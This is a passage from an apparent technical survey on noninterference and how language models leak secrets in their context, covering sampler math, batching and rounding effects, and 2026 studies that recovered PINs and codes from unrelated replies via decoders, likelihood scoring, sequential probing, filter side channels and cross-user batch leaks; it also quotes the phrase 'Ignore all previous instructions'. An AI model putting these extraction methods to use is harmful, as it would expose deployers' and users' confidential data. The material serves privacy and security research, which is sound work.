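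- Perfect: P(b = b*) ≤ ½, whatever the users do.
- Statistical: P(b = b*) ≤ ½ + s(k), where s belongs to a chosen class of small functions.
- Computational: the same limit holds for all users and adversaries whose running time is polynomial in k, and s is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/Q(k) for every positive polynomial Q.

The statistical level corresponds to a limit on the total variation distance δ between the two output distributions, since an observer's best guess of a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 is right with probability ½ + δ/2. The computational level allows a small chance of success because even an adversary with little computing time might guess the right key.

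Backes and Pfitzmann also prove that a secure implementation preserves noninterference at each level. An implementation is secure if whatever can happen to its users could also happen to users of an ideal system, and the users can't tell which system they are using. A designer can therefore prove noninterference for a simple ideal system without randomness and carry the result over to a real one that uses encryption. Backes and Pfitzmann apply this to a firewall that lets two users communicate while shielding them from everyone else.

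The computational guarantee depends on nobody having a fast way to break the encryption. It also describes what happens as the key length k grows, so the definition by itself gives no numerical bound on the observer's advantage at a fixed length, such as 128 bits.

### Why equal supports have no useful approximate version

The possibilistic test treats an output with probability 10⁻³⁰ the same as a likely one, although an observer who checked a billion outputs a second would wait about 30 trillion years, on average, to see it once. Adding such an output under only one secret makes a secure system fail the test. Even a large shift in probability among the existing outputs doesn't affect the result unless the probability of one of them drops to zero.

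If the test were softened to accept any system within a small distance of one that passes, it would accept every system with finitely many outputs. For example, a program that prints the PIN can be changed to print a random number instead with probability 10⁻³⁰. The changed program passes the original test, as the cosmic-ray system does, and its output distributions lie within 10⁻³⁰ of the unchanged program's, so the softened test would accept the unchanged program too. The same change works for any other program with finitely many outputs.

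Some graded measures work without probabilities. In an article on covert channel capacity, Lowe (2004) counts how many behaviours of a secret user a public user can distinguish. Such a count can separate a program that reveals one bit from one that reveals a whole file. But if the count depends only on which outputs are possible, the PIN printer gets the same score as a program that prints random numbers and never uses the PIN.

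Another option is to ignore all outputs with probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. This removes the problem of the 10⁻³⁰ output, but it requires the probabilities that the possibilistic test was meant to avoid. It also treats nearly equal probabilities differently when they fall on either side of the threshold. An output with probability 0.00000101 under one secret and 0.00000099 under another counts as possible only under the first. And the test still misses any difference, however large, between probabilities above the threshold.

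## What do the two definitions say about a language model's sampler?

Whether a language model passes the possibilistic test depends almost entirely on how its sampler treats very unlikely outputs. The sampler is the program that picks each token according to the probabilities the model computes.

### From scores to a token

At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores depend on the whole context, which includes the deployer's instructions, the conversation and the reply so far. A secret anywhere in the context can therefore shift the scores for an unrelated reply, as *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) points out. Here the secret input is part of the context, such as a PIN in the instructions, and the public output is the text the model generates.

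The softmax function turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summing over all tokens j.

T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Reproducibility* that changing the temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens.

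The sampler draws one token at random with these probabilities and adds it to the context. The model then computes new scores. The text ends when the sampler draws a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar et al., 2026) defines a language model as a function from a prompt and a context to a probability distribution over responses. For a fixed prompt, this function is the table of P(o | s), with one row for each secret the context might contain.

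### Why plain sampling always passes the possibilistic test

Three premises are enough to show that the test cannot fail:

- Every score is a finite number, and the temperature is above zero.
- The sampler draws from the full softmax distribution, without removing any tokens.
- The arithmetic is exact.

The exponential of a finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability in every context c. The probability of a whole text, including its end-of-text token, is a product of these token probabilities, so it is positive too. Every text within the length limit is therefore possible in every context, and the support is the same for every secret.

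The argument holds however the model was trained and whatever it usually writes. A model that answers nearly every question with the PIN still passes, because it gives every other answer a tiny probability. The designer of the PIN printer had to add a random draw to make it pass, but sampling from a softmax already includes one. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that a model sampled this way keeps the PIN secret.

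The probabilistic definition can distinguish between such models. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the temperature is 1, and two secrets lead to contexts A and B. For context A, the exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so token 1 has probability 7.389 / 11.107, or 0.665.

| Context | Scores | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
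| B | 2.2, 1, 0 | 0.708 | 0.213 | 0.078 |

The supports are equal, and the total variation distance is about 0.043. An observer who thinks both contexts equally likely and sees one token can guess the context correctly about 52% of the time. To reduce the error rate to 5% for each context, the observer needs about 1,260 independent draws, by the same normal approximation as for the two coins. Raising the temperature to 2 reduces the distance to about 0.025. The distance reaches zero only in the limit as the temperature goes to infinity, where every token is equally likely and the text is gibberish.

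### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Many samplers violate the second premise by removing unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order from the most likely until their probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities.

In the example, top-p sampling with p = 0.7 keeps both token 1 and token 2 in context A, because token 1 has a probability of only 0.665. After rescaling, their probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. In context B, token 1 has a probability of 0.708, which is above the threshold, so the sampler always picks it.

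The supports are now {1, 2} and {1}, so the system fails the possibilistic test. Seeing token 2 even once rules out B. If A is the true context, ten draws include token 2 with probability 96%.

Truncation also raises the total variation distance from 0.043 to 0.269. Processing a token after it has been drawn cannot increase this distance, but top-p sampling can because it selects which tokens to keep before the draw, using probabilities that depend on the secret.

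A different threshold can instead reduce or remove the difference between the two contexts. At p = 0.6, the sampler keeps only token 1 in both contexts, and the difference disappears. At p = 0.75, it keeps two tokens in both, and the distance is 0.037, slightly less than without truncation. But a long text has many steps at which the sampler could keep a token in one context and drop it in the other, and one such step can be enough to rule out a secret.

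Outsiders often can't find out whether a provider truncates, so they can't tell whether its models meet the premises of the argument above. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) lists the default sampling settings of the commercial models it queried as unknown, because the providers don't disclose them. Users of some recent models can't choose the settings either. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that the model ignores custom values.

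### Temperature zero

The softmax formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so by convention "temperature zero" means that the sampler always picks the token with the highest score. If the arithmetic is exact and no two tokens tie for first place, each context leads to exactly one text. The two definitions then coincide, as they do for any deterministic system.

At temperature zero, contexts A and B both lead to token 1, so the difference between their scores has no effect on the output, and the system satisfies both definitions. A third context, C, has scores (1, 2, 0) and leads to token 2. If the possible contexts are A and C, the system fails both definitions, and the total variation distance is 1. In a longer text, one such change can affect every later token, because each token depends on the earlier ones.

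At temperatures just above zero, the definitions give opposite results for A and C. At T = 0.1, context A produces token 1 with probability 0.99995, and C produces token 2 with the same probability. The distance between the two distributions is about 0.9999, so the system fails the probabilistic test, but it passes the possibilistic test because every token is still possible in both contexts. Lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0 makes it fail the possibilistic test too, although an observer would see almost no difference.

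(Fixing the sampler's random seed also makes the text a function of the context, even at a higher temperature.)

Users cannot always set the temperature to zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models do not support the temperature setting, and quotes DeepSeek's documentation, according to which changing the temperature of its reasoning model has no effect. Even when users can set it to zero, they may get different answers to the same request. Anthropic tells developers that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models.

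### Rounding

The third premise, exact arithmetic, fails on every real computer, so very small probabilities become zero. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, exp(x) rounds to zero once x falls below about −104, and in the 16-bit format float16 it does so at about −17. A token whose score is far enough below the top one can then never be sampled, and the model may fail the possibilistic test after all. With 32-bit numbers, this failure would concern outputs with probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁵, so we would learn as little from it as from the pass.

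Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which many language models use. Just above 1, the numbers bfloat16 can represent are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 to that gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

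The order of the additions can depend on other people's requests. Servers save time by running several requests through the model in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor splits up its sums. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on what else is in the batch.

At temperature zero, this matters when the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote a different word and the two answers diverged from there.

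Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often a small model's top token changes when a sequence is run in a batch of 32 instead of alone. Over 32,640 prediction steps, it changed 320 times in bfloat16, 45 times in float16 and never in 32-bit arithmetic. Running the same sequence alone twice never changed it. In a separate float16 run, all 62 changes came at steps where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of about 4% of steps.

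Even rare changes accumulate over a whole answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed in at least one token between the two conditions. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty reduced this to 38.1% by training the model to leave a wider gap between its top two scores, which lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Yuan and colleagues kept the temperature at zero and varied the type and number of processors and the batch size. Across the 12 combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

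At higher temperatures, rounding shifts the probabilities from which the sampler draws. Fu and colleagues ran each prompt 50 times alongside other prompts and tracked the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, but roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The largest shifts affected probabilities in the middle of the range. With two tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes a probability p by about

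p · (1 − p) · δ.

If δ = 0.1, this is 0.025 for p = 0.5 but only 0.001 for p = 0.99. The largest shifts Fu and colleagues found are about as big as the difference between contexts A and B.

Results from commercial services are harder to interpret. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent 70 prompts to 14 deployments of commercial models, five times a day for two days. None returned the same output every time for every prompt. Eight deployments rejected temperature zero and four ignored it, so random sampling could explain their variation. But Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it, and within one day its output still varied on 31 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's service and on 2 through Amazon's. Suzuki could observe these services only from outside and does not attribute the variation to a cause.

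A test on Suzuki's own server isolates the effect of batching. Eight senders submitted the 70 prompts to an open model at the same time. With ordinary software, the output varied on 58 prompts. With "batch-invariant" software, which keeps the order of the additions the same for every batch, all 350 outputs matched those produced by sending one request at a time. The run took 18% longer.

### The batch as a scheduler

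The batch affects a language model much as the scheduler affects a multithreaded program. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty say that a fixed batch shape gives the same result every time, but users can't choose the shape, because it depends on what else the server is doing. The batch shape is therefore an open choice.

At temperature zero, differences between batches can make the two definitions disagree again. Suppose "know" and "have" nearly tie as the most likely next word under two different secrets. If each word ranks first in at least one kind of batch under both secrets, both words are always possible and the system passes the possibilistic test. But "know" might rank first in most batches under one secret and in few under the other, in which case the system fails the probabilistic test.

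As with other open choices, we have to compare the secrets within each possible batch. This is enough only if the secret does not affect the batch. For example, a longer secret makes the prompt longer, which can change the order of the additions. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests with batches of 16, batching changed the gap between the top two scores at 54% of steps when sequences were 384 tokens long, but at no steps when they were 512.

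Batch-invariant software doesn't always remove this dependence. Suzuki lowered the number of prompt tokens that the server could process in one step, so that prompts arriving together had to share that limit. The outputs didn't change when the server handled one request at a time, but with eight at a time, 122 of 776 differed from the reference run, and 114 did in a repeat. How the server divided up a prompt depended on which other requests were present, and the software did not correct for that.

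Another user's request can also be the secret. The public output is then the observer's own reply, and noninterference requires that reply to be the same whatever the other user sends. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) states this requirement as batch isolation, which means that no request in a batch may influence another's results.

Ordinary rounding already violates the strict version of this requirement. But Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty attribute the effect to the shape of the batch, which would reveal little about what anyone wrote. Fu and colleagues suggest that an attacker might learn the provider's batch size, hardware or load.

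Some ways of compressing numbers create a more serious leak. In *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) examine servers that round a whole batch on one scale, set by the batch's largest and smallest values. An unusually large value in one user's request then makes the rounding coarser for every request in the batch. In experiments with two requests per batch, Foerster and colleagues recovered another user's text from changes in the probabilities returned with their own request. They expect larger batches and mixed hardware to make this harder in practice. Using a separate scale for each token removes the leak, and many servers already do this.

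### What the observer can see

For a language model, knowing how the system works includes knowing the weights, the numbers learned in training. Real observers may have only the text, the text and the weights, or the text and each token's probability.

An observer who has only the text can estimate the rows of the table by putting secrets they choose into the context of the same public model and collecting replies. They then compare the frequencies with those from the real system. Fairoze and colleagues study such observers and describe their results as a lower bound on what someone with more access could extract.

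An observer who has the model's weights can calculate the rows instead of estimating them. They put each candidate secret into the context and compute the probability of the observed text. In the example with contexts A and B, each occurrence of token 1 multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.708/0.665, or about 1.06, and every other token multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 1.15. Bhardwaj and colleagues rank secrets by a score of this type. If the sampler truncates and the observer knows the threshold, they can also rule out any secret under which the sampler would have removed one of the observed tokens.

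Giving the observer the weights does not change the total variation distance, because the output is still the same text. It only means that the observer does not have to estimate the distributions.

Hidden reasoning complicates the calculation. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's recent models leave it out of the reply by default. The probability of the visible answer is then a sum over every possible reasoning text r:

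P(answer | c) = Σ P(r | c) · P(answer | c, r).

There are far too many such texts to add up, so even an observer with the weights has to estimate the sum. Bhardwaj and colleagues turned the reasoning off in their main experiments, so the observer saw everything the model wrote. Hiding the reasoning cannot increase the distance between two secrets, since it only removes part of the output.

Some services return token probabilities along with the text, which makes the probabilities part of the public output. With exact arithmetic, they depend only on the context and the text so far, so an observer who sees 0.665 next to the first token knows that the context is A and not B. From the tokens alone, the observer would need about 1,260 draws to be 95% sure. The system fails both definitions, because the output "token 1, probability 0.665" can occur only in context A. This remains true at temperature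 zero, where both contexts lead to the same token, if the service still returns the softmax probabilities from before the choice. Rounding makes the returned probabilities vary, but an observer who can repeat the request can average out much of the variation.

Not every model gives this access. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user on Google's developer forum reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return token probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

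## How much do language models' outputs reveal about secrets in their context?

A language model that samples its words almost never satisfies probabilistic noninterference exactly, because a secret in the context can shift the score it gives every word. Researchers therefore have to measure how much an observer can learn from these shifts. In 2026 three groups of researchers hid a PIN, a code or a word in a model's context, told the model to keep it secret and asked for something unrelated. The models rarely stated the secret, but observers often worked it out from the replies.

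### Scoring candidate PINs

Bhardwaj and colleagues put a four-digit PIN in the instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, and added "Do not reveal the password." They then asked the model for ten different random even integers between 0 and 9999. Their observer sees the list, has the weights and knows the instructions except for the PIN.

The observer ranks candidate PINs by how probable each one makes the observed list. For a list of T tokens y₁, …, y_T, the score of a candidate s is

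score(s) = (1/T) · Σ ln P(y_t | s, y₁, …, y_{t−1}), summing over all T tokens.

The observer adds up the scores from all the lists and guesses the PIN with the highest total. Dividing by T gives long and short lists equal weight. Without that division, this would be Bayes' rule for an observer who starts with all PINs equally likely.

The simplest test had five possibilities: the PINs 1234, 4321, 8675 and 3141, and no password. From a single list, the observer picked the right one in 193 of 250 trials (77.2%), compared with 20% for guessing. Few of these successes came from copying, since accuracy stayed above 73% after Bhardwaj and colleagues removed every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit.

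The harder test used 50 new PINs, all 10,000 candidates and about 20 lists per PIN, again without copies and near-copies. Small shifts add up over repeated observations, as with the two coins. The top-ranked candidate was correct for 24 of the 50 PINs (48%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 61%), and the correct PIN was in the top five for 36. A random guess would be right 0.01% of the time. To save computing time, the search fully scored only about 300 candidates per PIN. It dropped the true PIN too early in four cases, so a complete search might do better.

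These results also give a rough lower limit on how much information the lists reveal about a PIN. Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, implies that an observer who correctly names 48% of equally likely PINs must have received at least 5.4 of the 13.3 bits in a PIN, or at least 0.27 bits per list on average.

How much leaks depends on how much the output can vary. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for integers from 1 to 10, the model wrote nearly the same list under all five conditions, and accuracy fell to 20%. Constant output reveals nothing about the PIN, and neither do numbers drawn independently of it. Qwen3-8B's lists depended on the PIN, so they revealed something about it.

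The observer also needs the right weights. Scoring Qwen3-8B's lists with either of two other small models, Phi-3.5-Mini and OLMo-2-7B, worked less well than scoring them with Qwen3-8B itself. Those two models also leaked less than Qwen3-8B when the observer scored each model's lists with that model's own weights. The search over all 10,000 candidates found one of six PINs for Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six for OLMo-2-7B. The task also favoured the observer, since both the secret and the reply were numbers. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave passwords with letters and replies in ordinary prose to future work.

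### Observers who see only the text

Because companies do not release the weights of most leading models, Fairoze and colleagues gave their observer only the text of the replies. They tested eight proprietary models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model's context contained a secret code of one, two, four or eight digits and an instruction never to reveal or hint at it. All 160 direct requests for the code, including "Ignore all previous instructions", failed.

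Harmless requests worked much better, especially requests for lists of random numbers. This observer chooses their own codes, collects the same public model's replies for each one, and trains a small language model, the decoder, to predict the code from the replies. Most tests used 1,000 codes for each model and code length, with ten replies per code and prompt, and set aside a tenth of the codes for testing. Decoders trained on the same replies with the codes shuffled did no better than chance.

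| Digits in the code | Best results | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole code: 100% for six models, 99% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% for GPT-5.4 nano | 10% |
| 2 | Whole code: 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 | Whole code: 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 | Average digit: 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

Each figure is for the prompt, decoder and number of queries that worked best. An attacker would make the same choice, but picking the best of many noisy results somewhat overstates the leak. The two-digit result also depends on the decoder having seen every test code in training. Fairoze and colleagues consider this realistic, since an attacker can easily try all 100 codes. In another of their tests, the decoder had to predict ten codes it had never seen. It got 43% of the digits right for Claude Opus 4.6 and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although that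 test also differed in other ways.

The four-digit result for Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't have this weakness, because Fairoze and colleagues kept the test codes out of the training data. It came from a series of questions in which the observer asks for 100 random four-digit numbers, guesses the first digit of the code, say 7, then asks for 100 numbers that start with 7, guesses the second digit, and so on. With fixed prompts, the observer recovered only 44% of the codes. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the series of questions recovered fewer codes than fixed prompts did, 23% against 44%.

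GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast resisted the attack. Neither leaked codes of four or more digits at a rate above chance. More training data did not help the decoder recover two-digit codes from either model.

Models' prose can also leak a secret number. In a further test, Fairoze and colleagues gave the models a one-digit secret and 178 requests from real users, then deleted every digit from the replies. A decoder that used a numerical summary of each reply's meaning still identified Claude Opus 4.6's digit 61% of the time, and one that used the length of the replies identified GPT-5.4's digit 41% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Open-ended prompts had revealed nothing detectable about two-digit codes, so prose may carry enough information to reveal a very small secret but not a larger one.

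They also tested personal facts by putting a random selection of facts about a user in Claude Opus 4.6's context and having it write texts such as work emails. A decoder then predicted whether a given fact had been in the context. It predicted yes for 64% of the facts that were present and 32% of those that were not. For example, it detected that the user had read two books about adoption, although the email never mentioned this. This leak is much weaker than the one for codes, and the test covered only one user's profile.

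An observer pays to train a decoder only once per model, because the same decoder works against every user of that model. At August 2026 prices, the replies needed for two-digit codes cost about $7 from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and those for the series of questions on four-digit codes cost about $5,000 from Claude Opus 4.6. The observer must also know how long the code is, but might not need access to the same model. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports success rates of up to 80% for attacks that use harmless questions and a weaker substitute model against models that handle images and text.

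All eight models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and these percentages may not hold for later ones. Some evidence suggests that further training can make the leak worse. For the open model OLMo-3-32B-Think, the decoder's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit code fell from 2.91 bits before the final stages of training to 1.37 bits after them.

### Avoidance as a signal

Fairoze and colleagues propose that the models leak because they avoid the value they are protecting. They define suppression as

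1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ,

where P(secret) is the share of the N-digit numbers in the replies that equal the code. Suppression is 1 if the model never prints the code and 0 if it prints the code as often as chance would. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was 0.63 with two-digit codes, so the code appeared at 37% of the chance rate.

Models that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between leaky and resistant models, and it doesn't explain the order among the leakiest. Better evidence for the link comes from contexts with several numbers of the same length, only one of which was secret. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the decoder recovered the secret number 54% of the time and the others 0.2% of the time, where chance was 1%. The model never printed the secret number, but it did print the others.

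Avoiding only the exact code would not explain all of the results. Leaving out one of the 100 million eight-digit codes changes the frequency of its first digit by about 0.00000001, yet the decoder identified the first digit of Gemini 3.1 Pro's eight-digit code every time. The model must therefore also have treated numbers that resemble the code differently. The series of questions makes avoidance easier to detect because, if the first three digits of a four-digit code are correct, the code is one of only ten numbers that start with them.

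Qwen3-8B, by contrast, seems to have listed the PIN more often than chance. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' five-way test, the PIN appeared in about 2% of its lists, whereas a random list of ten even numbers contains a given even PIN only 0.2% of the time and never contains an odd one. An observer can learn about the PIN from a model's tendency either to list it or to avoid it.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) found both tendencies in stories. They gave a model a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and asked it to write a short story without mentioning the word or hinting at it. The same model then read two stories written with different secret words and chose the one written with a given word, so chance accuracy was 50%. No story contained its secret word, but many were close to it in theme. One "violin" story described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant".

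In a second version, Holtzman and West told the writer to avoid all themes, images and words associated with the secret. The last column of the table shows the results if the observer always picks the story the reader rejected.

| Model | "Do not hint at it" | "Avoid all associations" | "Avoid all associations", answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
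| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 91.2% |

A score below chance can be as informative as one above it. When its word was "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over ninety, so a reader looking for patience picks the other story. If a reader is right with probability q, an observer who reverses every answer is right with probability 1 − q, so the answers are useless only when q is ½. The total variation distance between the two possible arrangements of a pair of stories is at least |2q − 1|, which averages about 0.82 over the word pairs for GPT-5.4 under the stricter instruction.

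The observer has to know in advance whether to reverse the answers. They can test this by giving the same model secret words of their own, but the right choice can depend on the set-up. GPT-5.4 scored 41.9% when the secret was in the deployer's instructions and 55.5% when it was in the user's message.

The stricter instruction does protect against an observer who must name the word without a list of options. Across seven models, readers with up to 20 guesses found the word in 45 of 210 trials under the milder instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stricter one.

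Each of these percentages comes from 420 comparisons, but the comparisons reuse the same 15 stories in different pairs and orders, so they provide less data than 420 independent comparisons would. Two other sets of words gave results in the same direction. With randomly chosen nouns, for example, four of the five models scored between 60% and 70% under the milder instruction, and GPT-5.4 scored 41%.

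Short jokes showed no leak, with scores between 46% and 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. For the other four it told a joke about a library, which it also told when it had no secret. If the model always told the same joke for the same word, an observer who knew the pattern could narrow the 15 possible words to four after hearing the library joke, but one joke per word is too few to tell whether the pattern is consistent.

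Small models did not leak secrets through their stories. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters scored at chance, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. Qwen3-8B, also a small model, did leak PINs, but Bhardwaj and colleagues' observer had the model's weights and could detect differences that a reader would miss.

A model has to process a word to avoid it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B. The classifiers detected a concept more strongly when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt did not contain it, even if the prompt described the concept without naming it. Bhardwaj and colleagues could read the first digit of the PIN from Qwen3-8B's internal activity with 98% accuracy just as the model began its list. These results show that the secret is available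 inside the model while it writes, but they don't show how the secret changes the text.

### Why removing the secret from the output does not help

An obvious defence, filtering out every reply that contains the secret, can create a leak where none existed. Suppose the secret is a digit s and a system prints random digits without using s. Each digit has probability 1/10 whatever s is, so the system satisfies probabilistic noninterference. If a filter then redraws every s until a different digit comes up, s never appears and the other nine digits have probability 1/9 each, so the output distribution now depends on s.

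An observer who knows about the filter can simply wait until nine different digits have appeared. Once j different digits have appeared, the next draw is a new one with probability (9 − j)/9, so the wait for it is 9/(9 − j) draws on average. The total is

9/9 + 9/8 + … + 9/1 = 9 · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9) ≈ 25.5 draws.

With probability 95%, 44 draws are enough. Before filtering, the digits had nothing to do with s, so all of this information comes from the filter. The system now also fails the possibilistic test, because each secret makes a different digit impossible.

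The same calculation for a four-digit PIN gives about 98,000 numbers, so a filter that removes only exact copies leaks the PIN slowly. A stricter filter leaks faster because each output rules out more secrets. Suppose a system printed random four-digit numbers after applying Bhardwaj and colleagues' strict filter. Each printed number with four different digits would rule out 60 PINs: the number itself, 23 rearrangements of it and 36 numbers that differ from it in one digit. After 200 numbers, as many as in 20 of their lists, an observer could rule out about 70% of the wrong PINs with four different digits, compared with about 2% under the exact-copy filter.

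Filtering also leaves the original differences in place. Let b_s be the probability that the filter blocks a reply when the secret is s. Every reply o that passes then has the probability

P(o | s) / (1 − b_s).

If a reply passes the filter under both s and s′, filtering changes the ratio of its probabilities under the two only by a constant factor. When the filter rarely blocks anything, that factor is close to 1, and the observer can score candidates almost as before. This is why accuracy in the five-way test barely fell when Bhardwaj and colleagues removed the near-copies.

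*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a similar attack on filters that stop a model from repeating its training data. The attacker guesses a piece of text and repeats it in the prompt so often that any capable model would continue it. If the model doesn't, the filter has probably blocked the continuation, so the guess was right. In a simulation with the open model GPT-Neo, the filter's list included 1,000 private encryption keys that the model had never seen. The attack recovered about 90% of them, using roughly 340,000 queries per key.

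A missing item can also give a secret away without any filter. Under the stricter instruction in Holtzman and West's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse. The story for the secret word "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. Suppose that each of the other 14 words leads to a lighthouse three times out of four and that "lighthouse" never does. After k stories with no lighthouse in them, the probability that the secret is "lighthouse" is

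1 / (1 + 14 · 0.25ᵏ).

This is 0.22 after one story and 0.82 after three, up from 0.07 at the start.

### Instructions, decoys and noise

Stronger instructions had opposite effects in different models. They reduced the leak in Qwen3-8B. In a rerun of the five-way test, where chance was 20%, accuracy was 79% with the usual instruction. It fell to 50% when Bhardwaj and colleagues told the model to act as if there were no password, and to 44% when they warned it that someone would check the output for leaks.

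Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the most under the most forceful wording, a long, formal confidentiality policy. Fairoze and colleagues' decoder got 64% of the digits of a two-digit code right under that policy, but only 5% under "Keep it private", which is below the 10% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. Fairoze and colleagues explain that a casual instruction produces little avoidance, so the decoder has little to detect. But they trained the decoder only on replies written under their usual instruction. A decoder trained on replies written under the casual wording might detect a different pattern, so the low score doesn't prove that the casual wording is safe.

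Holtzman and West also tried telling the model to focus on a decoy word instead of the secret one. For Llama 4 Maverick, readers' accuracy on the secret word fell from 79% to 51%, but they identified the decoy 71% of the time. The decoy helped less for DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and did not work for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A leaked decoy is harmless only if it is unrelated to the secret. In this experiment, each secret word always had the same decoy, so an observer who knew the pairs could identify the decoy and look up the secret. A real system would have to choose the decoy at random.

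Adding noise makes the secret's effect harder to detect. Bhardwaj and colleagues added random noise to the scores of the 22 tokens that Qwen3-8B uses to write numbers. They recovered four of six PINs without noise, one with noise of standard deviation 2, and none with noise of standard deviation 4. However, the runs without noise used 16-bit weights and the runs with noise used 8-bit, so Bhardwaj and colleagues do not claim that the noise caused the drop.

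Adding noise made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. Noise on the number tokens raised perplexity from 8.3 to 8.8 at a standard deviation of 2 and to 10.3 at 4. The same noise on every token raised it to 19.3 and 252, respectively. This kind of noise doesn't guarantee secrecy. If it halves the difference between the replies produced under two secrets, an observer needs about four times as many replies to tell the secrets apart.

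Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, describe a method that does provide a guarantee. At each step, it runs the model once with the secret in the context and once with placeholders instead, and draws the next token from the mixture

λ · P(token | with the secret) + (1 − λ) · P(token | without the secret).

The distance between this mixture and the distribution without the secret is λ times what it would be if the model used the secret freely. If λ is 0, the secret has no effect. At each step, the method picks the largest λ that keeps the mixture within a fixed limit. It measures this with the Rényi divergence of order 2, which for distributions P and Q is

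D₂(P‖Q) = ln Σ P(o)² / Q(o), summing over all outputs o.

This is never smaller than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so Pinsker's inequality applies to it as well. For example, if the limit is 0.0002 per token, a 100-token reply has a total divergence of at most 0.02. The total variation distance between the reply's distribution and the one without the secret is then at most 0.1. The distributions for any two secrets of the same length are at most 0.2 apart, even if the observer chooses the question and knows the weights.

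With one secret, the method must run the model twice per token, though the two runs can happen in parallel. A tighter limit also makes the text worse, because the model can use less of the protected information. Thareja and colleagues report perplexity six times lower than earlier methods with similar guarantees. Their guarantee covers only the parts of the context marked as sensitive. If a PIN appears twice and the marking software misses one copy, that copy is present in both runs and can affect the reply without limit.

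## Can noninterference be proved or tested for a randomized system?

Ryan pointed out that nobody can check noninterference by looking at a single run. For example, a system that prints random four-digit numbers will sometimes print the PIN, even though it leaks nothing.

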